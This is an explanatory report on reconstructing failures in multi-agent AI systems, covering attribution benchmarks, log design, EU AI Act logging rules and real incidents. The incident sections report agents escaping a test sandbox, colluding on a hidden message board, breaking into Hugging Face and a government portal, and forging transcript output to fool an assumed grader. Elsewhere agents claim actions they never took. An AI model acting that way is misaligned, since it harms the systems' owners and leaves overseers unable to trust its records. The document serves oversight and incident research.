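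In one task from the bug search, the proposed fix was a single line that added a missing field to a search. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working. A reviewer told to find problems gave it 25%, because a later function would drop the field from the response even if the search returned it. The fix failed. The second reviewer's doubt was useful because it pointed to a specific function, so a programmer could check it in minutes. Reviews like the second cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary ones.

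A harness could reject any uncertainty unless it comes with a check that would settle it and an explanation of what the answer would change. It could also flag wording that appears on many unrelated records. An agent can still get around these rules by inventing a trivial check, so the company should also track how often each kind of uncertainty changes a decision. The form should accept "none found" alongside a list of the checks the agent ran, so that an agent with no uncertainties to report doesn't have to invent one.

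## Whether reviewers can find the faulty step

A specific doubt in a record can prompt a check before any money leaves the company. If the money has already gone to the wrong account, a reviewer has to work back from the loss to its cause. Researchers call this failure attribution, which means identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step from the trace of a failed run.

Suppose the Norvik payment went to a fraudster, and the trace contains three relevant steps:

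| Step | Agent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Bank-details agent | Left the phone call out of its handoff |
| 5 | Checking agent | Compared the handoff with the payment rule and missed the omission |
| 7 | Payment agent | Paid €18,400 into the new account |

The loss becomes visible at step 7, but *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a visible symptom may follow from an earlier error. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success:

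decisive = 1 if the original run fails and the corrected run succeeds, otherwise 0

Under one definition, if several errors qualify, the faulty step is the earliest of them, which here is step 3. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they blame that agent, so here they would choose step 5. A reviewer can apply their definition only if the record shows which agent was responsible for the check.

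### The first benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems that used web browsers, files and code to answer questions. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. They worked from the logs and the websites the agents had visited, without rerunning the tasks, so each label is a judgement about how a corrected run would have gone.

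GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once. It found the faulty step most often when it read the log one step at a time, but still in only 14.2% of cases, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest logs (93 to 130 steps), every method scored close to zero.

The results were better when the researchers accepted less precise answers. On logs from the one hand-built system, GPT-4o picked a step within five of the faulty one 43% of the time. All three methods also identified the agent that caused the most failures in that system. Such a tool could help a company decide which agent to repair, even if it can't reliably explain a particular lost payment.

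In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) asked models to find every error in a trace. Annotators had marked 841 errors in 148 traces, and the strictest score required both the type and the location of an error. The best of eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on research tasks and 5% on coding tasks. The task was hard partly because the traces were long. The coding traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the models could not process them.

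About 42% of the errors were badly formatted output or ignored instructions. The researchers added constraints such as output limits to the coding tasks to provoke errors, so ordinary work might produce a different mix of errors.

The MAST taxonomy (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into 14 types in three groups, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes as problems in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and missing or incorrect verification. The types listed in *LumiMAS* (2025) include withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, either of which could explain a bad handoff. However, MAST labels a run as a whole, as In, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. If the Norvik payment were labelled "information withheld", a reviewer could not tell from the label which agent had withheld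 it.

MAST also assumes that the agents share a workspace. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), three of MAST's failure types, including loss of the conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. Other failures arise only when agents have private information or work for different people. A company whose agents deal with a supplier's agents would need categories for those failures too.

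### Removing parts of the record

The clearest evidence on what a trace should contain comes from TraceElephant, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues built from 220 failed runs by three agent systems. Their software captured every model request and response, along with tool results. They then removed parts of this record and asked an agent to find the fault. The agent could search the record and had the correct answer to the original task.

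| Record | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata (task, agents' configuration, system design) | 57% | 23% |
| Without the inputs to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper describes the difference between the last row and the first as a 76% improvement in finding the step. That figure is relative, and the absolute gain is 13 percentage points. This is still substantial, because the runs and the review method stayed the same and only the record changed.

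Reviewers need each agent's inputs to find where a fault occurred. The payment agent could produce the same output whether it ignored the condition about the phone call or never received it because of an earlier fault. Chen and colleagues estimate that a developer could not reliably identify the fault in at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, which records only outputs. A company should therefore keep the exact text that the receiving agent was given. The sender's copy of the handoff isn't enough, because the harness may have shortened it before delivery.

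The researchers also let the reviewing agent rerun the system from a suspected step and test a correction. This raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. When the agent had the complete record but no reruns, withholding the correct answer to the original task lowered step accuracy to 26.1%. This matters for companies because a reviewer of a real payment may not know at the start what the right outcome would have been.

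Even with a complete record and reruns, the reviewing agent chose the wrong step about two times in three. Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several specialists. Step accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of a run and 52% for those in the last third. An early planning mistake may have no visible effect until much later. The models in these tests included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and newer models may do better.

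The experiment removed whole categories of raw data. It did not add a list of blockers or the name of the next step's owner, so it can't show whether such fields would make the faulty step easier to find.

### How far experts agree

Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. In and colleagues hired three experts to examine 289 runs and mark every step they considered faulty, with a reason and the action the agent should have taken. All three experts marked only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked. Two experts marked 27.8%, and only one marked the other 56.1%.

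The experts sometimes disagreed about how to do the task properly. For example, one analyst expected the agent to search the web first, while another thought it could reasonably start by writing code. The researchers had given the experts no guidance on which approach to prefer, so the study's design is partly responsible for this disagreement.

Agreement was higher when annotators had to choose one step. For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, before the annotators discussed their choices. For both alpha and kappa, a related measure, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

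The question reviewers are asked also seems to affect how often they agree. In *AgentCollabBench* (2026), two people judged whether a single message broke a stated constraint or accepted a planted falsehood, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.74. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts looked for fabricated values in long transcripts, and their agreement was only 0.40. The studies used different material, so the gap isn't a clean test of narrow questions against broad ones. But it suggests that a record should let a reviewer check something specific, such as whether the payment agent paid before the log contained a confirmation. Two reviewers who know the payment rule should seldom disagree about that, even if they disagree about which of three agents was most at fault.

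Deshpande and colleagues describe high agreement on their error labels, but they measured how often reviewers changed existing labels. In 63 labelled traces, reviewers changed the labels on between 5% and 6% of the spans, the separate operations that make up a trace. A reviewer who can see a label may be inclined to leave it alone, so this figure doesn't show how often two people would independently mark the same error.

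Models also disagree about where failures occur. In *BenchTrace* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each marked the main failures in the same runs. Their F1 scores for agreement on location, where 1 is a perfect match, ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 across six tasks, even though marked ranges needed to overlap by only half to count as a match.

Because experts disagree, In and colleagues argue that a reviewing model should produce a ranked list of suspect steps. They ran each model three times and ranked the steps by how many runs had flagged them. They compared this list with the experts' ranking, using a score that gives most weight to the top of the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs of the hand-built system, where a random list scored 0.13. On shorter runs by automatically assembled teams, it scored 0.79 and a random list scored 0.31.

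They conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. That is only partly convincing, because they used newer models as well as a new score, and a good ranking doesn't mean the top step is right. Their practical advice is better supported. Combining three different models gave better rankings than running any one model three times, even when all three models came from OpenAI, and the best combinations also included Claude. A reviewer could therefore start with the steps that several models flag, and treat the list as places to look.

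### A graph from claims to evidence

A reviewer often starts with a claim in the agent's final report and wants to know what supports it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system that arranges the trace for this purpose. The system runs beside an unmodified session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Small programs called hooks run at set points, such as before and after each tool call, and save what they receive. LEDGER also copies the full session transcript, because the hooks may miss some events.

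A separate model, the tracer, then reads these records and builds a graph. The parts of the graph differ in how far a reviewer can rely on them:

| Part | Contents | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Trace Records | Messages, tool calls and results | Captured: software extracts them from the transcript by fixed rules |
| Evidence Nodes | One action with its result, or one file, table or plot | The tracer's interpretation |
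| Workflow Nodes | A phase such as "inspect", "execute", "validate" or "claim" | The tracer's interpretation |
| Edges | Relations such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports" | The tracer's interpretation |

A reviewer can start from a claim, follow a "supports" edge to a table, follow a "produces" edge back to the command that made the table, and open the original record of that command. But a "supports" edge is only the tracer's judgment, and it is much weaker than the joint receipts that Hu and colleagues tested, which tie a claim to exact words in a particular version of a source. Kim and colleagues say the tracer's choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the captured records visible. The dashboard also shows how the tracer built the graph, so a reviewer can check whether the agent or the tracer caused an apparent gap.

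They present two case studies, both with GPT-5.5. In one, the agent cleaned hourly air-quality readings and described the typical daily pattern. Its first script failed because it needed a software package that wasn't installed. The graph connected the failed command to the repair, the successful rerun and the checks on the resulting tables and plot. A reviewer could follow the reported pattern back through those files to the original data.

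In the other case, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks, that finds a shortest path visiting given points in order. The first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how the library's existing functions handle missing points, and added a safeguard and another test. The finished code contains a single function, and the agent's final status reported one passing test run. The trace shows both rounds of work and which test covered which behaviour, so a reviewer can see how much the agent's claim of success covers.

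These examples show that LEDGER's graph can display useful paths, and the design is reasonable for a review tool. But Kim and colleagues did not measure whether the graph helps anyone review faster or more accurately. They did not compare it with a plain log or plant errors for reviewers to find. They also leave for future work the question of whether the tracer would build the same graph twice from the same session.

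### What the agent says it did

The final status in the NetworkX example was accurate but incomplete. Agents also describe actions that they never took. In one trace from Deshpande and colleagues, an agent wrote that it would call the search agent with a detailed task, but its code only printed the task, so the search agent never received it. Someone who read only the agent's messages would conclude that it had delegated the work.

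MAST has a category for this kind of failure, "reasoning-action mismatch". In the customer-service tests by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 similarly promised actions but never issued the tool calls. These cases are good evidence that the problem occurs in different kinds of work, but they don't show how common it is in current agents.

A statement about an action is easier to check than a stated reason. If an agent reports that it asked Marta Ruiz to phone Norvik, the harness can search for the message, but no tool call can confirm that the agent paid an invoice because it looked genuine. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research on unfaithful explanations, in which the reasons a model gives do not reliably reflect what led to its answer. They conclude that reviewers should inspect the recorded actions as well as the stated reasons.

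The TraceElephant results suggest the same, because reviewers did worst with the outputs-only records, even though these contained everything the agents had written, including any reasoning in their messages. The harness can record the missing inputs without relying on the agent.

Captured text can still be false. LEDGER's lowest layer includes the agent's messages, and a message in that layer shows that the agent wrote those words, not that they are true. A record should therefore mark the origin of each entry. Wang and colleagues propose such labels for links between pieces of evidence, and the same idea works for ordinary fields. For the failed Norvik payment, the entries might be:

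| Entry | Origin | What a reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "I have asked accounts to phone Norvik" | Agent's statement | The agent wrote this sentence |
| No message to Marta Ruiz before the payment | Harness's log | The agent sent no request through the harness |
| Payment agent's input did not mention the phone call | Harness's log | The condition was lost before step 7 |
| "Step 3 caused the loss" | Reviewing model's inference | A person should check step 3 first |

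If the record put all four entries in one field called "events", a reviewer could easily take the agent's sentence as evidence that the request went out. With the labels, the contradiction between the first two rows is obvious, and software can search for others like it. The harness can make mistakes too. Dai and colleagues, for example, found omissions in SWE-agent's logs. Each entry labeled "observed" should therefore name the program that observed it.

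### Benchmarks that test part of the chain

To explain the loss fully, a reviewer would have to trace the false bank details from the fraudster's email into the supplier file, through the agents' claims and handoffs, to the payment. The tests described here cover parts of that path. Who&When and TraceElephant test whether reviewers can find the faulty step, but not whether a source supported the agent's claim. The support checks by Hu and colleagues test for that support but don't identify the faulty step.

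Wang and colleagues found the same gap in their survey of 26 benchmarks and datasets, including TRAIL. None of them evaluates the complete chain. Wang and colleagues applied a fixed rule to ratings of each benchmark, so readers can trace the result, but they made the ratings themselves, without an independent second coder.

To benchmark the whole chain, researchers could plant one false document, let the agents act on it, and then give some human reviewers the raw trace and others the same trace with labelled origins, open conditions and owners. They could then measure how often and how quickly each group traced the loss back to the document.

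## What investigators could reconstruct after real incidents

Investigators of a real incident have to work with whatever records survived, and unlike researchers who plant a false document, they don't know where the trail should end. Three cases show how much investigators can reconstruct from such records: the intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026, an OpenAI agent's entry into an Australian government portal a month earlier, and the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system.

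Three cases can't show how common any gap in the records is. They are also a selected group, because only incidents that someone noticed and disclosed can be studied. The organisations involved wrote much of the evidence. The cases are mainly useful for showing which questions investigators couldn't answer and which records would have helped.

### How Hugging Face recovered 17,600 actions

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a given software flaw. Some of the agents escaped their isolated test environment through flaws in Artifactory, a shared package store. Between 11 and 13 July, they then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

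Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, mentioned more than 17,000 recorded events. The company's later timeline gives about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, according to the summary that Schneier (2026) reprints in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the daily totals add up to 17,613.

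Most of this record came from outside Hugging Face. The agents had taken over a sandbox that a customer of another company was renting and used it as a base. While cutting off the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox. Its investigators deciphered most of the encrypted commands with a language model and matched the actions to the company's own server logs. Without the logs from the sandbox, they would have had only the server logs.

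The total counts only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and it starts on 9 July, two days before the agents entered the company's production systems. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face later corrected its description of how long the attack lasted. The whole campaign took about four and a half days, but the agents were inside its systems for about two and a half.

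The published timelines also disagree. Dubach, following Hugging Face, puts the first recovered command with full control of an outside sandbox at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report puts the first confirmed access of this kind at 11:34. If both mean the same sandbox, as seems likely, one company's records are missing more than seven hours of activity that appears in the other's.

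### What survived on OpenAI's side

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another.

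The agents had built the board out of folder names in Artifactory. OpenAI's copy of that part of the store held about 20 million entries. Of these, 1.2 million began with "zz", the agents' usual marker for a message, and most of those 1.2 million were fragments of files. The investigators reassembled about 6,000 files and identified about 63,000 other messages. A few thousand more messages that they could not fully sort bring the total to over 70,000.

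The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes while it reasons. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times within the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

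To estimate how much their dataset was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in the dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. But most of the transcripts had small gaps, often because a container had reset and erased recent activity, so the dataset covered only a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

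Some of the surviving records were false. The agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts, and some learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found such entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of those they found were small, obvious trials, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to detect.

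OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither report reconciles them. A hash chain would not have helped, because the output was already false when it entered the transcript, as were the altered test results in the experiment by Dai and colleagues.

### The cost of reading the logs

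Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The experts who labelled the Who&When benchmark needed about 27 minutes for each of their much shorter logs. Even at that rate, 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 585 hours. Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript.

The analysing agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent submitted code with a harmless-looking description to a private Hugging Face repository, and the analysing agent's account did not make clear that this was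 malicious and deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. A company that investigates its own agents could reduce this risk by having a different model read a sample of the same logs.

Hugging Face first sent its logs to commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Any organisation that expects to investigate an attack should check beforehand which model will process its logs.

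By early October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Anthropic told the Australian parliamentary inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no comparable breach in Australia, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Outsiders can't tell how reassuring that result is without knowing how many breaches such a search would miss.

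### Why the agents did it

Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked.

The transcripts give good reason to prefer the last explanation. By 9 July, the agents could already calculate the secret text, or "flag", that counted as the answer to each task. But they thought the grader would reject a flag unless their transcript showed that they had obtained it in the intended way, which was impossible for many tasks. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. An investigator who saw only the break-in could not have discovered this mistaken belief.

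The agents' written reasoning may not reflect everything that drove them. It is somewhat more credible than usual here because the agents tried to falsify their commands but showed no interest in changing their reasoning. They apparently assumed the grader would not read it. They often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help other agents.

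Outside readers can check only part of this. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed its seven questions with the investigators, selected the transcripts, and could remove non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in that report, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and stand by their conclusions, but they say that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of the wording and redactions. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation that covered such causes could take weeks or months.

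### Why the victim and the source found it on different dates

Hugging Face detected the attack through its own security alerts, cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the incident on 16 July, before it knew which model was responsible. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, even though it had received several earlier warnings about them.

In late May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and getting internet access that it should not have had. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to an ExploitGym run using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline and kept a copy of its storage. OpenAI resumed cyber tests on 7 July. It says that its incident response leaders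 did not know about the message board or its significance at that point.

One group of responders found the board on 27 June, but the people in charge a week later did not know about it. This resembles the lost conditions in the handoff experiments, except that here people lost the information. An owner's name on the June alert would not have been enough, because the on-call staff did make a decision. They also needed to pass on a blocker, such as "no new runs until agents can no longer message each other", with a test that someone had to perform. OpenAI closed some of the routes through Artifactory before it resumed testing, but the agents found another on 8 July.

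The companies made the final link by matching their records. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Each company had evidence that made sense only alongside the other's. The shared identifiers proposed by Kühlewind and Birkholz are meant to solve this problem. Agents that break out of a test are unlikely to attach such identifiers themselves, so the network equipment their traffic passes through would have to add them.

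OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours require escalation, which teams must respond and who may stop a run. It also estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but its report does not describe the test behind this estimate.

Several questions remain open or only partly answered:

| Question | How far the records answer it | Missing field or access |
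|---|---|---|
| When did each agent act? | Approximately | A time for every action |
| Who wrote each message? | Mostly, by matching messages to transcripts | A sender's identity that the agent could not choose |
| Why did many agents stop together at about 01:30 on 12 July? | Unknown to Wijk and colleagues | A logged reason for the end of each run |
| Did agents delete or change messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July? | Probably not | An earlier copy that the agents could not reach |
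| How did training produce this behaviour? | Partly, from OpenAI's own review | Independent access to the training runs |

The problem in the third row is the simplest to fix. The agents had not discussed running out of budget, so Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended those runs. A single log entry from the software that stopped them would have shown whether this was right.

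### The Australian portal

The second case involved a much simpler attack but a longer delay. OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria. After failing to get data from another agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved non-public files.

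Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails tabled in parliament, dates the breach to between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives 18 June. Both can be right, because it was still 18 June in the United States and in UTC. A record that gives a date without a time zone can make accurate accounts seem to conflict.

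The delay had three parts:

| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | No record that anyone had noticed; OpenAI's security team documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing old runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told Services Australia |
| 10 September onwards | About 36 hours, then several days | OpenAI's email waited in an inbox for tip-offs from the public; the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived |

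A named owner could have made the most difference in the second period. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. But an owner with the same instructions might have waited just as long, so the record would also have needed a deadline, a government recipient and a fallback, such as "notify with partial information if the facts are still unclear by 14 August".

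An owner at the receiving end could have shortened the third period by passing the email straight to the agency's security chief. But an escalation field could not have shortened the first period, because nobody had yet noticed anything to escalate. Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email, so Services Australia's own monitoring does not seem to have caught it.

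OpenAI has since reported another breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. It had also started monitoring training runs in real time, so the faster notice can't be credited to clearer responsibility alone.

The public accounts also differ on what the agent read. OpenAI reported in its email of 10 September no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, a Portuguese report on the hearing, lists credentials among the material the agent consulted. The agent's trace or the portal's logs might settle the question, but neither is public. OpenAI offered Services Australia supporting evidence, so the agency relies partly on records that OpenAI selected.

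### Horizon and the people it accused

Services Australia at least has technical staff who can question OpenAI's evidence. The subpostmasters who ran British post office branches had no such help when the Horizon system showed money missing from their accounts. Horizon was ordinary accounting software with no language model, supplied by Fujitsu, and the Post Office began to introduce it in 1999. The Post Office generally held subpostmasters responsible for the shortfalls and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

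In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. According to the public inquiry's first report, published in July 2025, about 1,000 people were convicted on the basis of Horizon data.

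Subpostmasters could print reports for their own branch, but Fujitsu held the detailed audit data. The Post Office could request extracts, though its contract limited how many it could get each year without paying extra. In many of the cases before the Court of Appeal, nothing indicated that the Post Office had obtained the detailed data before it prosecuted. The accused therefore had to explain a loss using reports that might not show its cause.

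The extracts could also mislead people who did obtain them. In 2013, Helen Rose, who worked for the Post Office, examined a disputed transaction at the Lepton branch in Yorkshire. Horizon had automatically reversed a bill payment after a connection failed, but the standard extract made it look as if the subpostmaster had reversed it. Fujitsu could see the cause in its fuller data, but the extract left out the field that showed where the reversal came from. Rose warned that people might misinterpret the same kind of data in prosecutions.

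Even with complete transaction data, a subpostmaster could not have learned about faults that Fujitsu already knew of. Fujitsu kept a separate log of known errors, which the Post Office at first resisted disclosing in the High Court case. The log became important evidence of the bugs once the claimants' expert could read it.

| Question | What the courts established | What subpostmasters lacked |
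|---|---|---|
| Could Horizon create a false shortfall? | Yes | The log of known errors |
| Could someone else change a branch's accounts? | Yes, Fujitsu's staff could | A record of remote changes that the branch could see |
| Did a person or the system make an entry? | Fuller data could show this for the Lepton reversal | The origin of each entry in the standard extract |
| What caused the shortfall at a particular branch? | The 2019 judgment dealt with the system as a whole and left most individual losses undecided | Detailed data from the time, and an independent expert to explain them |

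Someone accused on the basis of an agent's log could be in the same position. Suppose the log for the Norvik payment shows that Marta Ruiz approved it, but faulty software wrote the approval when her session expired. The entry could still have a valid signature and an unbroken hash chain. To defend herself, Ruiz would need the full entry with its origin, not just a summary that read "approved by M. Ruiz". She would also need a list of the known faults in that version of the software, details of any changes other people made to the record, and an expert who doesn't work for the company.

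## What laws require and what organisations keep

To defend herself against a false log entry, Marta Ruiz would need records that her employer or its software supplier holds. Whether she could get them depends on what the law requires those companies to record, how long they must keep it and who may ask for it.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main record-keeping duties to "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices, also counts. Paying suppliers' invoices isn't on that list, so the Act would probably not require any log of the Norvik payment. The Act would cover an agent that ranks job applicants. Suppose the same company uses agents to shortlist candidates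 for a warehouse job, and the agents reject an applicant called Elena Costa.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the full text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these logs should help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor it after selling it, and help the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, monitor its operation.

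The article lists minimum contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The provider of a hiring agent has to work out which events to log for the three purposes.

Under Articles 19 and 26 of the Act's 2024 text, providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

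Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. It covers most kinds of system listed in the Act's Annex III, including those used in hiring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Costa could therefore ask why the company rejected her, but Article 86 doesn't entitle her to the log itself.

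### When the duties apply

In July 2026, the EU postponed the logging duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start date for hiring and the other Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need to comply were late.

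The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market at the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that starts using a hiring agent in November 2027 and never significantly changes the agent's design might never have to meet the logging requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

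Article 86, which gives a right to an explanation, lies outside the postponed part of the Act, and the Omnibus did not amend it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date stayed the same, apart from provisions with their own dates. So the right seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers decisions based on "high-risk" systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether Costa could use the right before then. If she could, the company might have to explain a decision it hadn't been required to log.

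### The draft logging standards

Two standards are meant to turn Article 12 into technical requirements. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems. Its European companion, EN 18229-1, refers to it and adds requirements specific to the Act. If the EU cites the European standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

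ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of the international standard, describes a typical log entry with five parts: a time, the source of the entry, a code for the event type, the data, and a severity or priority level. Possible data sources include "decision handoffs" between AI systems. The draft doesn't require a fixed format, and its sample data structure is optional.

One of its requirements is that a timestamp should include the time zone or give readers a way to work it out, which would have avoided the confusion over the date of the Australian breach. The provider must also explain which events the system logs and why, and what the system does if the log runs out of space. An auditor could use these explanations to distinguish an event that didn't happen from one the system was never designed to record.

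VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by a German engineering association, summarises what the draft requires logs to contain. Most of it concerns errors. A log should include the failed operation, any retries, the fallback, who was notified, the escalation and the recovery steps. This resembles the record of a blocker, but it covers a technical failure, so it may miss an agent that never asks for a missing approval and runs without any error.

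The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), defines an event more broadly. It includes an expected change that does not occur, so a log could record that nobody made a required phone call. But its definition of traceability is narrower than a reviewer might expect. The logs must contain enough information for the provider or an authority to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A hiring agent could meet that requirement even if nobody could work out why it rejected Costa.

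The table compares the two articles and the international draft with the fields that matter in a handoff.

| Field | Article 12 | Article 86 | ISO/IEC 24970, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Database and matching input, for remote biometric identification only | "Main elements" of the decision, after the event | Inputs and outputs relevant to detecting events |
| Stated confidence | – | – | No dedicated part in the typical entry |
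| Named uncertainties | – | – | Could go in a free-text annotation |
| Blockers | – | – | Failed operations and fallbacks |
| Next-step owner | –; names the people who verified a biometric match | –; the deployer must answer the request | Escalation steps, but no dedicated owner in the typical entry |

None of the three specifically requires an agent to state its confidence, list its doubts or name who acts next, though none rules it out. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because they can miss failures in delegation, oversight and grounding. This is a reasonable reading of Article 12's purposes, because a deployer can't monitor a hiring process properly without knowing who was supposed to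 check the shortlist. But Article 12 doesn't mention delegation, so a provider could argue for a much less detailed log. The Commission has to issue guidelines on these duties, which could settle the question.

Sahu points out that neither the Act nor ISO/IEC 24970 prescribes a shared record format with integrity protection, which would make tampering evident. The European draft defines "integrity" as accuracy and completeness, which a hash chain can't establish. A company that tells a customer its logs have "integrity" should say whether it means tamper-evidence or accuracy and completeness.

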